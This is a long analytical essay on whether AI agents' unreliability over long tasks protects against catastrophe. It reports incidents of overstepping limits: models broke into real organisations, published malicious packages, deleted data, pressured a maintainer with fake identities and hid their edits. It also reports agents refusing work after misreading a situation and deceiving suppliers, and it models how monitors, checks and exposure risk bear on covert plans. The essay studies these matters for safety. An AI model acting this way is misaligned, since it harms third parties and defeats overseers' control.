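With a daily review and an agent that works five times as fast as a person, *t*<sub>max</sub> is 120 hours, or three working weeks for a person. The agent may well fail at a task that hard, since extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.6 again gives it about a one-in-five chance of success. But if it succeeds, the reviewer will have had one day of warning instead of the expected three weeks.

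Premise 1 has two parts that are easy to confuse. Time horizons are evidence about whether a model can complete a difficult plan. Whether anyone notices the plan in time depends on how long it takes by the clock and how often people check.

Speed helps an agent less when its plan has to wait for other people and institutions. The agent cannot make a bank approve an account sooner or a colleague answer a message overnight. A plan that depends on many such responses takes closer to the time a human would need, and gives people more chances to become suspicious.

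### Unauthorised access during tests in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what agents can do when nobody is watching them closely. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth case emerged in August. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the accidental internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

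In its later assessment of the four cases, Anthropic (2026) describes what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that deliberately scan new packages.
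- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the exercise shut down automatically, went looking for it and broke into unrelated organisations' systems. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

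In its wider search for such cases, Anthropic first filtered about 481 million transcripts down to 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found no others as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting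 real-world harm.

The two sets of results show very different rates of this behaviour, and neither is a good estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. For Mythos 5 in AISI's test, the rate was about one in five. AISI's agents were all attempting one difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

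These incidents are weaker evidence for short routes to harm than they might seem. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's cases took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 decided to publish its package within about 70 actions but needed more than 1,300 more to do so, mostly because it had trouble meeting the requirements for an account. If anything, this long chain of dependent actions counts against premise 2, the claim that models cannot sustain such chains. The clearer lesson for premise 1 is that the whole chain fitted into a single session that nobody interrupted.

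Agents can also combine their work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July. They also found that the wider group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not. When instances communicate, their actions are no longer independent, and a series of actions can continue after any one instance stops.

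### What the models were trying to do

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now identifies two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (biased reasoning), and they persisted with a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

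For Mythos 5, the evidence of bias is strong. Anthropic showed other instances of the model the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without context. They classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion about only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but continued with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned that way of publishing the package only after an explicit message that the system was live, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

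Even so, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in its four cases. One experiment with the research model fits this finding well. When the instructions let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A model using the exercise as cover for its own goal would have had less reason to leave.

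AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. But AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions had real effects, and some of their behaviour went beyond what Anthropic saw. When people publicly challenged the malicious code, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's finding of no concealment or coordination therefore applies to its own four cases, not to Mythos 5 in general.

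An agent that takes an assigned task too far is a different threat from one with a persistent goal of its own. The first agent's aim normally ends with the task, and its developer can reduce the danger with clearer limits and a way to stop. A persistent goal would carry over to the next task, and the model might behave well until a better opportunity came along. None of these incidents is good evidence of such a goal, but they do show that a model can cause serious harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. An argument about whether a model can pursue a dangerous goal leaves out this kind of harm.

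Losing track of its limits can make a model more likely to cause this kind of harm. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns. It was still pursuing its objective after the limit on how to pursue it had lost much of its influence. People who make the argument from long tasks count a lapse like this as protection because they assume the model will forget something the harmful plan needs.

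### Why catastrophe may still take many steps

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that it is about catastrophe, not harm in general. People respond to harm by revoking access, warning others and repairing the damage, so a model would have to keep overcoming their responses to turn one successful act into a disaster. Each move would depend on the last, so the plan would be long again.

The incidents partly support this reply. PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out more thorough monitoring, better-protected test environments and stricter requirements for outside partners.

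The pilot report similarly treats its pathways as creating conditions in which a catastrophe could happen later, not as catastrophes in themselves. Anthropic thought it could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of its research if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. It also suggested that catching Opus 4 trying to copy itself to an outside server might reduce risk by more than a successful attempt would increase it. Keeping the copy running there would take sustained work near or beyond the model's limits.

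A simple way to see what the reply requires is to write

$$\text{damage}\approx r\times T$$

where *r* is the damage done per hour and *T* is the number of hours before people stop it. A short plan stays short of catastrophe if *r* is modest and *T* is small. The reply has less force where a single act does enormous damage at once, or where people cannot undo it. Nobody can make a leaked secret confidential again, for instance.

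*T* can also be much longer than an hour. AISI contained the unsanctioned behaviour quickly once its general security monitoring raised an alert, but the behaviour had started up to three days earlier. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The January incident with Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes recent tests as exposing gaps in the monitoring and containment of AI agents.

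Better monitoring should shorten *T*, though some monitors have the same weakness as the people they replace. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on these incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

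The reply can also turn an inability argument into a control argument. An inability argument can rely on resistance from the world at large, such as a bank that closes an account or a stranger who refuses suspicious code. If the plan is long only because the developer is ready to intervene, the argument depends on control, and the developer has to show that, for each short route, somebody would notice the harm and could reverse it in time.

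## Why agents fail on long tasks and how errors accumulate

If a catastrophe does take many dependent steps, the argument from long tasks holds only if agents keep failing at tasks like that. Whether they will depends partly on why they fail. One explanation is that an agent makes errors at a fairly steady rate, so a longer task gives it more chances to make one that causes it to fail. The other is that its planning breaks down: it misreads its situation, forgets a constraint or commits to a bad plan, and never recovers.

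The two accounts have different consequences for safety. If an agent fails because it makes mistakes at a steady rate, someone can check each stage of a long project and redo the bad ones. A model that fails at month-long projects might then complete them without becoming more capable. Checking each stage helps much less if the agent's overall plan is wrong.

### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave the first account its simplest mathematical form. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, for something that has survived so far, the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

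$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/H}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

A task made of many small subtasks would produce this curve if the agent had to get every subtask right and each carried an independent risk of failure. The curve matched METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks do have this subtask structure and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

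The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as *H* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, about the longest METR had reported for a public model by November 2026, would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. It would complete a 160-hour task, roughly a month of full-time work, 1.6% of the time.

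### Whether the chance changes during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* to the formula:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

The hazard rate is constant when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Every AI model in the analysis had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

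The choice of curve makes a large difference for the tasks that matter to a safety argument. The table applies three curves to the same 27-hour horizon. The logistic column assumes that the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a ratio in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
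| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 1.6% | 13% | 18% |

With the flatter slope of Claude Opus 4.6, the logistic curve would give about a 26% chance of success on the 160-hour task. A month-long plan therefore has either almost no chance or about a one-in-four chance, depending on a choice that the data do not settle. Estimates differ just as widely at high reliability, and Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". In the fits that Ord compared, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, though both matched the data about equally well.

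People had a *k* of about 0.37 in the same analysis, so their success falls off more slowly on long tasks. In METR's original data, they succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them with about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Another explanation he offered is that the human curve pools people of different ability, and those still succeeding on longer tasks are mostly the more able ones.

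The same effect can arise from pooling tasks. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 50 hours on the other half. It would complete about 48% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched this result would predict 23% success on sixteen-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 40%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier kind. The pooled curve makes the agent look more reliable the longer it works, although its hourly chance of failing is constant within each task.

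Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Most agents have a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, which is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task. No amount of further data of the same kind would distinguish these possibilities. The finding that changed Ord's mind therefore describes the curve correctly, but it does not show how an agent's hazard changes during a task.

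#### What repeated attempts reveal

Running the same agent on the same task several times is more informative, because it shows how much tasks differ. GPT-5, for example, got the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, all six would match only about 3% of the time, or 5 to 7% at the easy and hard ends of the range METR looked at. Across METR's whole data set, 83% of the sets of attempts were unanimous, according to Zhao, compared with about 60% if failures were independent.

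Failures cluster on particular tasks. A 50% success rate partly reflects a mix of tasks that the agent almost always completes and tasks that it almost always fails. This is evidence against the view that agents fail at random, and it weakens the case for retries, since an agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

Zhao also used the repeated attempts to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no sign that it falls. For all five leading models in METR's older data set, the estimates suggested that the hazard rises. This result was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared there when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured directly. The estimate also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, which Zhao tested in a controlled setting and found to be false.

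### How one error leads to another

Testing whether agents make errors at a steady rate requires a task in which researchers can check every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up the matching number and adds that number to a running total.

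If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects itself, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls to one half is

$$H\approx\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Small improvements on single steps can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, which is one reason to doubt that a limit on long tasks will last.

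The models did much worse than this formula predicts. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors when it answered without written reasoning. Single-step accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. With an error-free record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more false answers the researchers put into the record, the worse the models did on the next step. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the pattern of its own past mistakes.

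Self-conditioning persisted in larger models, and asking models to check their own answers only partly corrected it. Removing old turns from the record reduced the effect. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show it at all, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models also completed far longer tasks. In a test of how many steps a model could perform in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per ten thousand steps.

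This weakness therefore mostly affects an older type of model. Kwa and colleagues noticed a similar change in transcripts of failed runs. The older agent tended to repeat failed actions, while the newer one was much more likely to try something else. A safety argument that relied on models compounding their own mistakes would already be out of date for the best models, at least on simple tasks like this one.

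Reasoning models can still deteriorate in a different way, making more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of sums in which each result feeds the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. In a repeat of the experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A second model, from OpenAI, showed a larger gap. Most of the effect in the first model, and about half in the second, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which gave the model more material to search through.

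When Zhao gave the first model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This strongly supports outside checks, because the verified value removed the difficulty added by the task's length as well as catching errors. But somebody had to supply a value known to be right, which is easy for sums and much harder for a half-finished investigation or business deal.

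### Collapses in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a job that gives them more room to misjudge their situation than sums do. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. These tasks are not difficult, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages. The agent's working memory holds only the most recent part of the record, so it has a notepad and databases to make up for this.

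Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, below its starting balance, and every model had runs that went off course.

The disasters usually began with a small mistake: the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. They were due later that day, so the attempt to stock the machine produced an error. The agent could have waited and checked again. In one run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business was failing and decided to close it. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime and then refused to do any more work. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake, later stopped using the correct format for its tools, and spent about 1,300 messages describing actions without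 taking them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

Neither simple account fits these runs well. The first mistake was an ordinary slip. Any inventory check would have exposed it, and one at the right moment would have saved the business. But the agent built a plan on this mistake that no longer had much to do with selling snacks, and the plan ruined the run. Checking whether each later email was well written would not have prevented this. Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent hundreds of messages declaring that its business had failed, then noticed the date on an old email, realised that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

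A full working memory doesn't explain the failures by itself either. Sonnet stopped making sales about 51 days after its memory filled, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger working memory than with a smaller one.

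#### A year without collapse

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515 after starting with the same $500. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. In the same month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that broke down and wrote to the FBI in its third week would not earn averages like these. However, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best agents can now keep a business running for a year but do not manage it especially well.

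Agents can also keep up conduct that nobody asked for. All three models in the September report deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Writing a dishonest practice down as policy is a simple way for an agent to stay consistent over a long run.

A low score no longer shows that a model lost track of its task, either. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report published by 新智元 in November, described how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after suspecting throughout the year that the business was a test. The model followed a coherent policy that was poor for making money. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

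Real businesses have been harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, and sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can stay coherent. But it suggests that an AI system funding itself from its own earnings, as in one of the routes to catastrophe, would struggle to find customers even if it never lost track of its plan.

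### Which failures grow with length

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to sort agents' failures by cause in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes eight. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining separate jobs. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

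A language model assigned each failed run to one or more of seven categories, including misunderstood instructions, false assumptions and errors that build on earlier errors. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. In a typical memory failure, an agent forgets a condition it was given at the start. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control.

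This is the best direct evidence for the second account, but the categories are somewhat loosely defined. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on only 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model matched the human labels at 0.84, while the human labellers matched one another at only 0.61. If people often disagree about whether an agent planned badly or assumed something false, a model's labels cannot resolve the disagreement. The number of steps agents could handle also varied widely between domains. A simulated robot could fail at a sequence of three moves, while web agents handled that many steps well.

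In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. They describe much the same kinds of failure, in which an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done or drifts away from its goal. They also report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. They list as an open problem whether reliability on long tasks "admits any general predictive theory at all". That caution seems right, given the problems with the half-life model.

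### What checks and retries could do

If an agent fails at a constant rate, splitting a long task into shorter pieces does not by itself improve its chance of finishing. The constant-hazard agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 1.6% chance of completing its 160-hour task. If that task is split into 20 pieces of 8 hours, the agent completes each piece about 81% of the time, and its chance of completing all 20 is still about 1.6%.

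Now suppose that a reliable check follows each piece and that the agent may try each one up to three times. If the tries are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.186³, or about 0.6%. The chance of finishing the whole project is

$$(1-0.186^3)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

So the same model goes from almost certain failure to an 88% chance of success when only the arrangement around it changes. Smaller pieces raise the chance further, to above 99% with a check after every hour of work.

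A covert plan is different, because failures can give it away. Let *p* be the chance of completing a piece and *e* the chance that a failed try exposes the plan. Even with unlimited retries, the agent completes a piece before exposure with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+e(1-p)}$$

If *e* is 30%, this comes to about 94% per piece and 27% for all 20. Checking after every hour raises the 27% only to 29%, because the agent still fails about four times in 160 hours of work, however finely the work is divided, and each failure carries the same risk. Checks can therefore make an honest project almost certain to succeed while a secret one remains at serious risk.

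The 30% is an invented figure, though, and the result is very sensitive to it. If only one failure in twenty is discovered, as in the earlier example of a clumsy saboteur, the chance of finishing is 80%. The next table shows how the other assumptions affect the result.

| Conditions for the 20 pieces | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try each | 1.6% |
| Three independent tries, perfect checks | 88% |
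| Three tries, but checks miss one bad piece in ten | 58% |
| Three tries, but the agent can never do one piece in ten | 12% |
| Unlimited tries, each failure has a 30% chance of exposure | 27% |
| Unlimited tries, each failure has a 5% chance of exposure | 80% |

The evidence counts most strongly against the assumption that tries are independent. METR's repeated attempts show that agents often fail the same task every time. In the fourth row, the agent still succeeds on 81% of first tries on average, but it can never do one piece in ten, and only 12% of 20-piece plans contain no such piece. An agent could sometimes choose a route that avoids a piece it cannot do, so 12% is too low for plans with many possible routes. It is about right for a plan that has to pass through particular obstacles, such as one company's security system.

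The constant rate is also doubtful. If the Weibull or logistic curve is closer to the truth, the agent completes an 8-hour piece only 72 to 74% of the time. With three tries at each piece, its chance of finishing the whole task is then 63 to 70%. The chance of success for the covert plan with a 30% risk of exposure falls to between 11 and 14%. An agent that works in short pieces therefore does worse under the curves that predict the most success on one long task.

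The third weak point is the assumption that checks are perfect. When a program crashes or a bank refuses an account, the agent learns clearly that the step failed and loses nothing. But the vending-machine agents failed because they misread information they already had, and the agent that deleted its backup could not have tried again. An agent carrying out a covert plan also needs to check whether anybody has noticed, and people who have noticed have good reason to hide it.

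## How people and organisations complete projects longer than their own attention

People do worse on longer tasks too, including the skilled professionals METR timed. Yet people build railways and compile encyclopaedias, which take years. They are no less distractible or forgetful over those years than over a single day, so something other than sustained attention must explain how they finish.

### Finished parts that survive an interruption

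Herbert Simon argued that people cannot examine every option, so they search selectively and settle for something good enough. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he described problem solving as trial and error guided by signs of progress. Suppose a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, that falls to about five hundred.

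Simon's best-known example is about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the group he is working on.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Tempus then completes only about one watch in every 23,000 attempts, while Hora completes nine groups out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computing course at MIT, corrects the arithmetic. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step, the expected number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts is

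$$S_k=\frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora makes 111 groups at about 10.6 steps each, or 1,174 steps, so Tempus needs about 1,970 times as many. Simon's ratio was wrong because he counted the work lost per interruption instead of per assembly.

The ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is one in a thousand, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Stable parts matter most when a project is much longer than the usual gap between interruptions, as any project lasting years is, because people sleep, fall ill and change jobs. Hora also benefits only because a finished group stays finished and a lost one can be rebuilt. Similarly, in the retry calculation for AI agents, splitting up a task helped only when the agent could check each piece and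 try again.

Simon thought that organisations are built in much the same way. Employees usually deal more with their own department than with others, so in the short run each department works almost independently. Over a longer period, it depends on the others only in broad terms. For example, an engineer designing a bridge needs to know the total budget but not the daily work of the accounts office.

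Dividing work also lets people delegate it. Saltzer gives internet addresses as an example. No central office could invent a unique name for every computer in the world, so a central body created "edu" and left the names within it to somebody else, who created "mit" and left the names within that to MIT. Nobody has to know the whole list. But Saltzer also warns that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

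### Plans that settle later choices

Stable parts protect work already done, but someone still has to return to the same project the next day instead of starting another. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

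Such plans are usually partial. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to decide how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, which leaves a taxi or the bus. He can fill in the details one at a time, without considering the whole weekend at once, because his plans determine what he still has to decide and rule out some of the options.

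This works only if people do not constantly reopen their plans. Donald Davidson, another philosopher, had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to follow if the beliefs behind it turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks the downsides of reconsidering. Suppose someone on the way to the theatre learns of a concert nearby that might be slightly better. Reconsidering takes effort and could upset other arrangements, such as meeting a friend at the theatre. If switching would add 5 units of benefit but reconsidering would take away 8, it is better to keep the plan even though it is no longer the best one available.

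Nobody can do this calculation every time, so people rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman argues that keeping a plan without reconsidering it is reasonable if the habit behind it serves the person well in the long run. The same habit can keep a person or a company working on a project they should abandon.

### Changes of mind and personal rules

Some changes of mind come without any new information. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains these by how people value delayed rewards. In Ainslie's model, a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away has a present value of

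$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Because this curve is steepest close to the present, a small reward can overtake a larger one as it gets near. Suppose that *k* is 1, that an evening off is worth 40, and that working that evening brings a reward of 100 two days later.

| When the person compares them | Evening off | Working |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | 5 | 10 |
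| On the evening itself | 40 | 33 |
| On the evening, counting the next two weekly evenings as well | 47.7 | 49.2 |

A week ahead, the person prefers to work, but on the evening itself the preference reverses, although neither reward has changed. This would not happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by a constant percentage, because the ratio between the two rewards' values would stay the same.

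The last row shows how a personal rule, such as "I always work on Thursday evenings", can help. The rule works only if the person believes that tonight's choice predicts the choices on later Thursdays. The choice is then between three evenings off and three evenings of work, and working wins narrowly. A single lapse can weaken that belief, and excuses for an exception are easy to find. A clear rule, such as no television before dinner, is therefore easier to keep than a vague one about working harder.

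### If-then plans and what the trials found

People often fail to act on their good intentions. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions* reports that people acted on their intentions about health only 53% of the time. Many forget. Among women in one study who had meant to examine their breasts but had not done so, 70% said they had forgotten.

As a remedy, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed deciding in advance when, where and how to act, for example, "If it is 5pm on Monday, then I will jog home from work." The person no longer has to remember the goal all day, because the chosen moment is a cue to act on it.

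In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that these plans had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals, so the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The effect was 0.61 for getting started and 0.77 for not getting derailed later. In one of the clearest examples, described by Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005), 92% of women who planned when and where to make an appointment attended cervical cancer screening, compared with 69% of those who did not make such a plan.

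Later results are more mixed. Across 642 tests, the average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on what researchers measured, and it was larger when people had a strong goal and rehearsed the plan. But *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) found that asking gym members to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks had no effect on how often they went. The estimate was precise enough to make a substantial benefit unlikely, although most members believed that planning helped. Prompting people to plan a flu vaccination worked only at sites that offered the vaccine on a single day. Simple plans may therefore help most with a single action at a definite time, but a long project needs repeated effort.

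### Surroundings and other people

All these methods still rely partly on the person, but *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson, 2009) argues that people get most of their self-control from outside themselves. It compares self-control to arithmetic. Most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, because they forget the intermediate results, but they can do it easily with a pencil and paper. Similarly, someone who seems to have great willpower has often arranged their life so that they need very little.

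Heath and Anderson describe several such arrangements. People put their running shoes in front of the coffee maker to remind themselves to go for a run, and lay out clothes the night before to make it easier to start. Removing a bookmark makes it slightly harder to waste time on a website. Other people provide stronger support by noticing who is late, sharing out the work or nagging. Deadlines often work even when everyone knows they are artificial and nothing bad will happen if somebody misses one.

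Wieber and Gollwitzer, in *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, report that 15 to 20% of people in general procrastinate, compared with 80 to 85% of American college students. Heath and Anderson, who use students as part of their evidence, point out that new students have just lost their parents' supervision and their usual place to study, and that procrastination at college is a poor predictor of a person's later working habits. Students also have more essays to write than most people, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from losing those supports. But if procrastination were a fixed character trait, procrastinating at college should predict later habits better than it does.

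Heath and Anderson also note that the most effective supports are often "not built by us but built for us". A new employee arrives to find a timetable, a filing system and a manager already in place. Organisations also keep written records, so that one person can continue work that another began, and have a second person review work for mistakes that the first has stopped noticing. Roles outlast the people who hold them, so if a chief engineer resigns, the job, its files and its unfinished decisions pass to a successor.

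### Seventy years on one dictionary

The first edition of the *Oxford English Dictionary* took 70 years. The Philological Society, a learned society in London, decided in 1858 to make a new dictionary, and the last part was published in 1928. Its editors aimed to trace every English word through dated quotations. K. M. Elisabeth Murray tells much of the story in *Caught in the Web of Words* (1977), a biography of her grandfather James Murray, the dictionary's best-known editor.

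The project nearly failed in its first twenty years. It had a clear aim and many volunteers, who read books and copied quotations onto slips of paper. But the first editor, Herbert Coleridge, died in 1861 at the age of 30. The next, Frederick Furnivall, had many other interests, and volunteers gradually left. By the time Murray took over, parts of the collection were missing. The slips for words beginning with "Pa" were found in Ireland, where people had used many of them to light fires.

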